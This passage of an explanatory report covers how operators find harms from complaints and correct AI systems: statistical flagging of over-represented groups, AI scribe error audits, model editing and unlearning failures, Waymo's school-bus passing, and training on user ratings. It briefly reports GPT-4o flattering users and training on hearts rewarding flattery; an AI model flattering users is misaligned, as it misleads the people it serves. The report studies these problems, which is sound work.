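Here *t* is how often harmed members of the group report and *f* is how often unharmed members do, each divided by the whole population's average reporting rate. The formula holds only if *t* is larger than *f*. With *β* = 1.5, *t* = 2 and *f* = 1, at least half the group must have been harmed. For the vaccines, the researchers assumed that *f* was at most 2. Setting *β* to 2 as well makes the numerator zero, so the flag implies only that some of the young men's reports were genuine.

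The comparison also doesn't account for how often young men would have got myocarditis without the vaccine. Dai and colleagues mention that each group's expected rate could be used as the benchmark, but they did not use it. Their vaccination figures were approximate because the government published coverage by age and by sex but not by both together.

Above all, someone had to know to look for myocarditis. The researchers selected only myocarditis reports before running the test, and they suggest that the doctors' early case studies could have prompted a database administrator to do the same. The test did not discover the side effect, but it could have shown sooner who was at risk.

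An operator that tested 1,000 different side effects in 29 groups would need a threshold of ln(290,000), or about 12.6, which would take only a little over twice as many reports as testing one side effect. The harder problem is that someone has to define each harm before the test can count it. People may describe a new kind of harm in many different words, and a form with fixed categories may scatter their reports across those categories. Grouping the text of reports by topic, as the hospital did with physicians' comments on its AI scribe, is a better way to find a harm that nobody has named. The test can then show whether some people suffer it more than others.

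### Mortgage refusals

The second example concerns mortgage lending. In 2021, journalists at The Markup found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals from 2019, even between applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints could have revealed these disparities. No suitable set of complaints existed, so they simulated one from the records of about 183,000 applicants refused by three large lenders. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low compared with her income.

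They divided applicants by race, sex and age into 115 groups and tried three assumptions about who complains. In the first, 90% of the refused applicants with healthy finances complained, compared with 10% of those who were struggling. In the second, everyone complained. In the third, the people with the weakest cases complained most. These are the average results over 100 random orderings of the reports:

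| Who complains | Reports before first alarm, *β* = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, *β* = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants who were struggling | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In the slowest case, one of the 100 runs produced no alarm within 40,000 reports.

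The test performed better here than its guarantee. When struggling applicants complained most, one group's ratio of reports to harm was 2.7 times the average, so a flag at *β* = 1.2 guaranteed only that the relative risk was at least 1.2/2.7, or 0.44. The first group flagged had a relative risk of 1.65 on average. But the researchers could check this only because they had the full loan records, which an outsider with only complaints would lack. A quicker version of the test, with a looser guarantee, did worse. At *β* = 1.6, under the same reporting pattern, it raised its first alarm after 271 reports on average, about groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05.

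Real complaints would also arrive much more slowly. If 1% of refused applicants complained, a lender would have to refuse about 64,000 people before it received 638 complaints. A low debt-to-income ratio does not prove that an applicant should have received the loan, so an alarm would be a reason to examine the lender's decisions but would not establish discrimination.

Whether anyone acted on the alarm would depend on the law and on who enforces it. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report* states that the bureau no longer uses *disparate impact*, the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect on a group, even if nobody intended it. The test detects this kind of effect, so a charity that ran it on mortgage complaints today would have to take the result to someone other than the CFPB.

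In both examples, the operator also needs to know each group's share of users and needs reporters to state which groups they belong to, and a reporting channel may not have this information. The reports must also be independent of each other. One physician wrote nearly a third of the comments on the hospital's AI scribe, and the test would count each comment as separate evidence about that physician's specialty. Counting each person once would fix this, but anonymous reports make that difficult.

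Comparing groups cannot reveal a fault that affects everyone equally. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have reached all kinds of users, so no group may have sent more than its share of the complaints. To find such a fault, an operator has to compare the total number of reports with the number it would normally expect, as VAERS does, and then find out why the total has changed.

### Why the number of reports is not an error rate

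The CFPB received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. The nearly fourfold rise from 2023 to 2025 is unlikely to mean that financial companies treated people four times as badly.

The number of reports depends on at least four things: how many people use the system, what share of them it harms, how many harmed people report, and how many reports are false. A rise in any of these can raise the total, so the total alone doesn't show which of them changed.

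The CFPB blames the rise in complaints, 88% of which concern credit reporting, on credit-repair businesses and others misusing its complaint system. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) quotes its description of a system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims". But the CFPB's published figures explain only part of the rise. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud, while the total grew by more than 3.4 million. A single credit bureau made over 90% of those returns, so the figure may reflect that company's policy as much as the honesty of the people complaining. Companies also reported giving relief in more than a third of cases, which would be odd if nearly all the complaints were invented.

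Mondaq's *Consumer Complaint Narratives, Controversial From The Start* (2026) offers another possible explanation, that AI tools now make it easy to send complaints. According to the article, the US Federal Trade Commission, which also collects consumer complaints, does not seem to have had a similar surge. That is evidence against a general worsening in how companies treat people, but the AI explanation is a guess. If it is right, a change in an operator's reports from last year to this year will reflect how easy it has become to complain as well as how many mistakes the operator makes.

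Differences between places are just as hard to interpret. The CFPB received more complaints per resident from Georgia than from any other state, and the fewest from Vermont. Georgians may have more trouble with their credit reports, or they may be more likely to know about the CFPB or to hire a credit-repair business.

### How many of an AI scribe's notes are wrong?

An operator that wants an error rate has to audit a sample of outputs, including those that nobody complained about. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this for three commercial AI scribes in *One note in three*. Their results show that even an audit does not produce a single error rate.

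The researchers gave the scribes 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 came from a collection of American appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 then searched each note for errors twelve times. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 read each of these candidate errors alongside the transcript, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. The panel accepted 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Some were dangerous. For example, one note gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultations were by telephone.

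The researchers then took 115 of the notes and compared the results of different reviewers and instructions on the same 1,295 candidate errors:

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Full panel, told to reject where defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject where defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
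| Claude Opus 5, told to accept whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So between 28% and 97% of the same notes counted as faulty, depending on the standard. Fox and colleagues do not regard either figure as the true rate. Two clinicians, working separately, agreed with 32 of the 33 accepted errors they checked, which suggests the strict standard rarely counts something harmless as an error. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Either the strict standard misses a lot, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because the clinicians accepted almost everything.

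Combining this audit with the hospital's scribe feedback, in which physicians commented on 0.93% of appointments, does not give even a rough reporting rate. This applies to both 3.3% (0.93% divided by 27.8%) and 1.0% (0.93% divided by 96.5%).

A reporting rate can be calculated only if both numbers come from the same notes. Here they come from different consultations, and perhaps from different products, since Fox and colleagues do not name the scribes. The hospital's physicians were seeing real patients in 2024 and 2025, while the audited scribes processed recordings and scripts in 2026, without the patient records that a hospital's software might supply. The lack of records probably raised the error rate, because the scribes sometimes invented a patient's name or sex. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of faulty notes falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. Also, some of the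 hospital's comments did not describe errors.

The hospital could calculate a proper rate from its own notes if it still had the recordings. A simple random sample would be wasteful, as only about nine in every 1,000 notes have a comment. It would do better to review all 467 notes with comments and a random 500 of the 49,656 without, using one written standard for both. Suppose the reviewers found errors in 390 of the first set and 30% of the second. The hospital would then estimate about 14,900 faulty notes without comments, and a reporting rate of

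390/(390 + 14,900) ≈ 2.6%.

A different standard would still give a different answer, but at least the hospital would know which standard it had used.

Reports can help with choosing that standard. The strict panel accepted only 4.3% of the sampled complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. In the hospital study, Dai and colleagues found 34 comments about formatting and organisation problems, such as examination findings that the scribe had put in the section for the patient's history. The physicians thought these problems were worth reporting, though an operator might reasonably dismiss them as trivial. The audit gives a much better idea of how common errors are, and the comments show which errors bother the people who have to use the notes.

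### Collections run by outsiders

People outside the operator can also collect evidence, and they can avoid some of these problems by gathering ordinary experiences as well as complaints. FairFare, which Dai and colleagues describe in their paper on aggregated reporting, collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Its organisers wanted to know how much the companies were underpaying drivers and what drivers earned on average, which requires data from both normal and bad trips. Dai and colleagues say the results helped drivers organise and directly affected legislation.

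Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran a similar project on YouTube in 2020 and 2021. Volunteers used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to report videos they wished they had not seen. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

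Many drivers and viewers had already suspected these problems. Dai and colleagues argue that the statistics made it impossible to dismiss those people's experiences as isolated cases. But both projects measured something specific, so, like the over-representation test, they depended on someone knowing roughly what to look for. Their participants were also volunteers, and people who install an extension to report regrettable videos may regret more of what they watch than most viewers do.

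Many outside audits also depend on foundation funding, and projects often close when it ends. UberCheats, a browser extension praised for its work on drivers' pay, no longer exists.

Outsiders can save money by using reports that someone else has collected, if they have access to them. Until August 2026, the CFPB published consumers' own accounts of their problems if the consumers agreed. ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* describes how these accounts helped lead two of the organisation's journalists to a large lending business, owned by a Wisconsin tribe, that charged some borrowers 600% interest or more. A few months after they published their findings, the tribe settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general. It denied the allegations but agreed to stop lending in the state and to forgive outstanding loans there. The article shows that outsiders can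 find a pattern in complaints, though not that the reporting caused the settlement.

The CFPB stopped publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints on 14 August. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026), the bureau's reasons were that it cannot verify the accounts, that they come from an unrepresentative group of people, and that they can unfairly damage a company's reputation. Some complaints named the wrong company. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, argues that removing the accounts hurts consumers. The bureau still collects complaints and shares them with other regulators, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Stops Publishing Consumer Complaint Narratives And Visualizations*.

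The CFPB is right that these written accounts cannot show how often a company mistreats its customers. But the public can still see the number of complaints in each category, and those numbers come from the same unrepresentative group of people who complain. They are easier to mistake for an error rate than a borrower's description of a $1,200 loan that would cost her more than $11,000 to repay.

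## Choosing a correction, making it and checking that it worked

Suppose a hospital finds that its AI scribe has recorded the wrong dose in 40 notes. Staff can fix those notes the same afternoon, but the scribe will probably make the same mistake tomorrow. The hospital could also tell physicians to enter doses themselves, press the vendor for a new version or stop using the scribe.

### From one outcome to the whole system

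The table starts with corrections that affect one person and ends with those that affect everyone. The times are rough estimates and depend on how well the operator has prepared.

| Correction | Speed | How long it lasts | Side effects | Who can usually authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse one outcome | Minutes to days | Permanently, for that person | None for others, so the next similar case goes wrong too | A reviewer with power to overturn decisions |
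| Correct a source document or record | Minutes to days | Until another source overwrites it | Copies elsewhere stay wrong | The record's owner, sometimes another organisation |
| Block an output | Hours | While the filter recognises the wording | Some true or harmless answers disappear | A safety or support team |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Until someone rewrites the prompt | Answers change in unrelated conversations | The product team |
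| Roll back | About a day, if the old version still exists | Until the next release | Old faults return and recent improvements go | Managers in charge of releases |
| Edit or retrain the model | Days to months | Until later training undoes it | New faults that are hard to predict | The model's developer |
| Restrict a use | Hours to days | While someone enforces it | People lose a use that mostly worked | Senior managers, a business customer or a regulator |
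| Withdraw the system | Hours, or longer if others depend on it | Until someone brings it back | Everyone loses the benefits | Top executives, a business customer, a regulator or a court |

An operator can combine a quick correction with a longer-lasting one, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling the model back. The hospital could have physicians enter doses by hand while the vendor works on a fix. The hospital can restrict or withdraw the scribe on its own, but it cannot retrain a model it does not own.

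The right correction also depends on the kind of complaint. A lender that mistyped an applicant's salary should correct it and check other files for similar mistakes. If the lender's form has no box for a new job contract, it has to change the form and let reviewers make exceptions until the new form is ready. If the complaint is about the approval threshold, a senior manager should decide openly whether to lower it, because that decision determines who bears the losses.

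### A false statement in a model's weights

A clerk who finds a false record of a conviction in a database can change one entry, and every later search will return the new value. A chatbot that makes the same false claim is harder to correct. Its operator first has to find out where the claim comes from. If it came from a web page, the page's owner can correct the page. If the chatbot saved it in a note about an earlier conversation, the operator can delete the note. Otherwise it probably comes from the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training and that determine how likely each next word is.

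No single weight in the model stores the claim that the schoolteacher was convicted. The model may have learned the claim from a document in its training data. Or the claim may not be in the training data, and the model may produce the word "convicted" because that word often follows a name in a question about crime. In that case, there is no document to remove.

*Model editing* tries to change one fact without retraining the whole model. Meng, Bau and colleagues described an influential method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats part of the model as a lookup table. Text about the teacher produces a list of numbers, *k*₀. The model multiplies this by a matrix of weights, *W*, and the result influences the words that follow. The editor calculates a different result, *v*₀, that would lead to the right words, and replaces *W* with

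*W*′ = *W* + (*v*₀ − *Wk*₀)(*C*⁻¹*k*₀)ᵀ / (*k*₀ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₀).

Here *C* summarises the lists that ordinary text produces. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*₀ gives exactly *v*₀, as intended. But text about something else, with a list *k*, also receives a fraction of the edit:

(*k*₀ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*₀ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₀).

The fraction should be close to zero for most text, but it could be substantial for text about someone with the same name, who might really have a conviction.

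An edit can also change too little. Cohen, Biran and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that editing methods often failed to change the facts that follow from the edited one. An edited chatbot might deny the teacher's conviction but still say that she lost her job because of it. In their tests, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

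Published success rates for editing can be misleading too. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier tests fed models the correct words while they were answering. When the models had to write the answers unaided, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row, which is a serious problem for an operator that wants to edit its model for every valid complaint.

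*Unlearning* aims instead to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. The models' accuracy on the other removed facts then recovered to as much as 88% of its original level. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues stored the weights of unlearned models less precisely, a common way to save memory. This raised the share of supposedly removed knowledge that the models retained from 21% to 83% on average.

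These experiments mostly used models much smaller than today's leading chatbots, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But they give an operator good reason to doubt that a false statement is permanently gone just because the chatbot has stopped making it. Further training or compression might bring it back, even if nobody is trying to recover it.

For the teacher, a filter on claims about her criminal record is therefore a sensible first step, and data protection law may require the operator to do more. The operator also has to check that the filter works. If the chatbot used to make the claim in 2% of answers, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without it, since

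0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The questions should vary in wording, and some should ask about her job or about other people with her name, to catch side effects of the correction. The operator can repeat the whole set before each release.

### How often a correction follows

Xiao, Zou and colleagues, in *What Comes After Harm?*, looked at what happened after 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection of controversies involving AI. They used entries submitted before December 2024:

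| What followed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 51.0% |
| An investigation | 33.7% |
| Legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% |
| Fines, dismissals or other penalties | 10.8% |
| A change to the system's design | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| A change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4.4% |

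The researchers group these responses by purpose. A quarter of the incidents led to a remedy, such as removal, a penalty or compensation, and a fifth led to reform, such as a redesign, a withdrawal, or a new law or policy.

Of the responses, 280 were corrections, meaning removals, redesigns or withdrawals, and not penalties or compensation. Some incidents may have had more than one correction, so the share of incidents that led to any is between 11% and 26%.

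Most of the collection comes from public sources such as news articles, so it includes too many famous cases and misses changes that companies made quietly. A language model did most of the classification and agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions they checked, so the figures for rare responses are especially rough. The percentages are not a reliable guide to ordinary complaints, most of which never reach a newspaper.

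The withdrawals include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which kept producing offensive content after several attempts to fix it. Xiao and colleagues warn that a company may later bring back a discontinued feature in another form. Companies made 109 of the 112 design changes, usually at their own discretion. The people affected rarely had any part in the outcome, except by complaining publicly or suing.

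### What makes an operator act

A hospital could discuss complaints about its AI scribe every month and still change nothing. To prevent this, it can decide in advance how many complaints will start a review, name someone who can stop the system, and keep the system paused until the review is finished.

The hospital system whose physicians commented on their scribe received 72 comments about medication in about 17 months, or 4.2 a month. Suppose it had started a review whenever it received seven or more in a month. If the comments arrived independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would have caused a review about once every eight months. A threshold of ten would have reduced this to about once every seven and a half years, but the hospital system would have taken longer to notice a real deterioration.

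Because one physician wrote so many of the comments, the hospital should count physicians as well as comments. It should also raise the threshold as more appointments use the scribe. The hospital should act on some reports without waiting for others. For example, one confirmed tenfold overdose is enough reason to stop the scribe from recording doses.

If managers set the threshold for pausing the system only after complaints arrive, they will be tempted to wait for a few more, particularly if a pause would delay a launch. For the same reason, the person who can stop the system should not need permission from anyone whose targets depend on keeping it running. A pause also shifts the burden of proof from the people complaining, who had to show that the system was dangerous, to the operator, who has to show that it is safe to restart. Pausing is easy to justify if physicians can type their own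 notes for a week, but much harder if patients would go without care.

Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis from Montréal, works out such arrangements for AI that cities use to assess public space, for example when deciding which pavements to repair. It proposes a four-tier recourse scheme with time limits, and divides authority among five bodies:

- The project team fixes problems within the use that the city has approved.
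- An AI and ethics office in the city department checks the documentation and the vendor's compliance with its contract.
- A "deliberative cell" of 12 to 18 people, mostly residents chosen to reflect the city's diversity, reviews disputed questions and can recommend a pause, a revision or withdrawal.
- A council committee authorises high-impact systems and major changes in what they may do.
- An independent office hears appeals, monitors complaints and can order audits.

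A pilot should be paused if a cluster of complaints indicates systematic harm or if the system is used beyond what the city approved. Mushkani also wants the contract to state when the city may pause or roll back the system and which office can do it. Without such a clause, a city might need the vendor's permission to stop using the planning tool in the way the contract prescribes.

The scheme gives residents' complaints a route to people with power, but a city would have to fill in some details. The scheme describes its triggers without saying how many complaints make a cluster, so someone must decide. The deliberative cell meets quarterly, with extra sessions when complaints accumulate, and during a pilot it can recommend a pause but not order one. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), a related paper, likewise lets the cells recommend a pause or rollback and leaves changes of scope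 to council committees. For an emergency, the city would need an official who can act the same day. The thesis uses a worked example, not a trial, to show how the scheme could fit Montréal's public works.

### Did Hyperscribe's corrections work?

Hyperscribe, made by the US company Canvas Medical, listens to medical appointments and turns them into entries in the patient's electronic record, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 comments that clinicians sent between September and December 2025. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, while the share of positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. The researchers take this as evidence that the company's process of collecting complaints and fixing problems works.

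One clinician complained that Hyperscribe had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The software keeps a record of each stage between the recording and the finished entry, so staff could trace the mistake to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart.

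Complaints about this problem then fell to two, but there had been only eight in the whole period. Because staff made both changes, the comments cannot show which one helped.

Other complaints were about misfits. Clinicians disagreed about how much detail a note should contain, so no single setting would suit them all. Canvas let each clinician write their own instructions, with examples of the notes they wanted. This corrects a misfit well because it helps one clinician without changing everyone else's notes.

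The overall figures are less convincing. Four of the nine researchers work for Canvas and developed Hyperscribe, the other five helped to evaluate it, and the company paid for the study. The people who interpreted the comments therefore had reasons to hope for improvement, though this does not make the results wrong. In the published summary of its investigations, the company marked "improvement made" only six times and "customer education" seven times. It uses the second label when it judges that the system worked as designed and the clinician expected something else.

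More importantly, the mix of comments is not an error rate. Suppose clinicians sent 14 comments in September, of which 11 reported errors. That is 78.6%. If they reported 11 errors again in December but also sent 26 compliments and requests for new features, the share of errors would be

11 / (11 + 26) ≈ 30%.

The number of errors would be the same. To tell the difference, the company would have to compare reported errors with the number of appointments, which Shah and colleagues do not do. Even that might mislead, since frustrated clinicians can stop commenting or stop using the product. The researchers argue that the continued comments suggest users had not lost interest, but acknowledge that the comments may come disproportionately from enthusiasts.

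The company had a second source of evidence. Twenty clinicians wrote marking criteria for 823 cases, most of them real appointments, and the researchers used an AI model to score notes from seven versions of Hyperscribe against these criteria:

| Version | Median score | Score that three quarters of notes reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
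| Stricter format for data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Separate processing for sections of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Changes to the prompts and software did not raise the median. It rose by 11.4 points when Canvas switched to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers conclude that better models contributed more to the gains than their own engineering did. Clinicians may have complained less in December largely because of those models.

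The engineering may still have helped in ways the test could not measure. For instance, clinicians had complained that they could not stop a recording once they had paused it, and the company redesigned the buttons. The test scored finished notes, so it could not show whether the redesign solved that problem. A fix for a rare confusion between speakers would also have little effect on the median of 823 cases.

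The test took much more time and money than the comments. The clinicians spent 919 hours on it, and computing cost about $25,000, though testing another version adds only around $3,600. To get stronger evidence about a particular fix, Canvas could give the fix to half of its clinicians at first and have reviewers count the errors in both groups' notes without knowing which version wrote each note.

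### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, one of Waymo's driverless taxis in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives a media report as the reason and lists no complaints from the public.

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its own school buses, which have cameras that film vehicles passing while the stop sign is out. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, but the video showed violations going back to the first week of classes in August. The district's reports reached the company as traffic citations, which are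 mailed to a vehicle's registered owner.

Waymo's monitoring had also picked up an incident on 22 September in which a car slowed for a bus and then drove on too early, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In October, engineers studying a rise in such events found a cause. Software released on 20 August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. It could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move the car on to make room. The account does not say whether the citations or the federal investigation prompted the engineers' work.

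On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent software update, which the company installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November to say it had improved the software. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's reply, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter.

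Those five violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because the last was on 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software. A violation on 1 December is much stronger evidence, because every car had the update by then. In that case, the bus had been showing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

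NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until a more thorough fix was ready. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. The company refused. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) quotes a district spokesperson as saying that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment". In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company says it believed the updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers.

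The district had video, a count and a specific request, but it had no power to stop the cars. Waymo can restrict its service quickly when it chooses to. In 2026, when its cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones on freeways, it limited freeway driving while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them had already received the update by 17 November, so the recall involved no new software. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. The district had recorded more violations than that, starting before 25 September, so some may have had causes that the update was not written to correct.

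An incident on 12 January 2026 certainly involved a remote worker's mistake, which correcting the car's own reasoning about buses could not have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, says that a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, which somewhat supports Waymo's point about human drivers.

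By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. It had risen by five in about eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week, compared with an earlier rate of 1.5 a week. The update may have helped, but the eight weeks included school holidays, and the count does not show how often Waymo's cars encountered school buses.

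On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was an adequate remedy. NHTSA said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). In Austin's count up to January, 19 of the 24 incidents happened before Waymo had finished, so NHTSA must know of later incidents or incidents elsewhere.

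Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. But citations also depend on cameras, school terms and police. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car illegally passed the bus, before and after the update. Waymo's engineers were already analysing the rate of these events in October 2025, so the company should be able to publish it.

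## Training a model directly on user feedback

A chatbot's operator can collect users' ratings, or the messages they send after an answer, and train the model to give more of the answers people liked and fewer of those they disliked. The operator doesn't have to diagnose the problem first, as Waymo's engineers did when their cars were passing school buses. This method costs little because nobody has to read the feedback, but it also means that nobody checks whether a complaint was justified or can tell the person who complained what came of it.

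### From a thumbs-down to a changed model

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which pellets fit a BB gun the shop sells. The chatbot refuses to discuss weapons, and the customer clicks thumbs-down. The operator stores the conversation and the thumbs-down.

One way to train on such records is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce

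1 − σ(*fβ*(*r* − *z*)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and *r* is the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The term *z* measures how far the model has shifted overall, and *β* sets the strength of the effect. With *β* = 1 and *z* = 0, the refusal starts with a value of 0.5. If training halves the refusal's probability, *r* is −0.69 and the value falls to 0.33, so training makes the refusal less likely.

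An operator can also train a separate *reward model* to predict how users will rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done at Meta, where the reward model predicted whether users would attach a heart to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. The chatbot's model wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model helped pick the best one, and training made similar answers more likely.

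The customer only clicked, so his reason is lost at the first step. The record may also omit that he was in a shop that sells BB guns. The same refusal would be right for someone who had just threatened a neighbour, and training could make refusals rarer in both cases. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users seldom like being refused. Removing such examples with a safety filter barely helped.

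People who don't rate messages have little influence on training. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and the training data treated all the others as unloved, so satisfied users who gave no rating counted the same as annoyed ones. Hearts were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. A man whose chatbot calls him a chosen one might well heart its messages, but his worried partner has no way to rate them.

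Training also changes the model for everyone who uses it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) compares using a single reward model for everyone to giving everyone the same shoe size. Training is therefore a poor way to correct an answer that doesn't suit a particular user, since the old answer may have suited other people well.

### Does it make models better?

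Many people who never click a feedback button react in their next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with a comment or clarification in 26.5% of the messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.3%. They were talking to the chatbot rather than reporting it, but such messages often include the reason for the user's reaction, which a click leaves out.

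Because some reactions are hard to interpret, *Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a model decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict before scoring it. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort don't count as clear verdicts.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on follow-up messages without scoring them at all. For each word of the original answer, they calculated

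ln[*p*(word, given the conversation and the user's next message) / *p*(word, given the conversation alone)].

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet". The user complains that he wanted only yes or no. After seeing the complaint, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so the logarithm is negative and training makes them rarer. If the user had changed the subject, the logarithm would have been close to zero and training would have hardly changed the model.

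The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 conversations chosen at random:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
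| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most of them shrink or vanish without the selection.

Jin and colleagues got a bigger improvement by having another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrite answers that users had objected to, then training it to prefer the rewrites. OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's in 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% after. When the researchers hid the objections and had the model answer again, the figure still reached 46.3%, so what users wrote added only about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain.

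Much of the gain also depended on using a reward model to filter out poor data. Without this step, the gain was only 2.5 points. Which users' comments count therefore depends on another model's scores. Ten human judges did confirm the overall improvement, preferring the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons.

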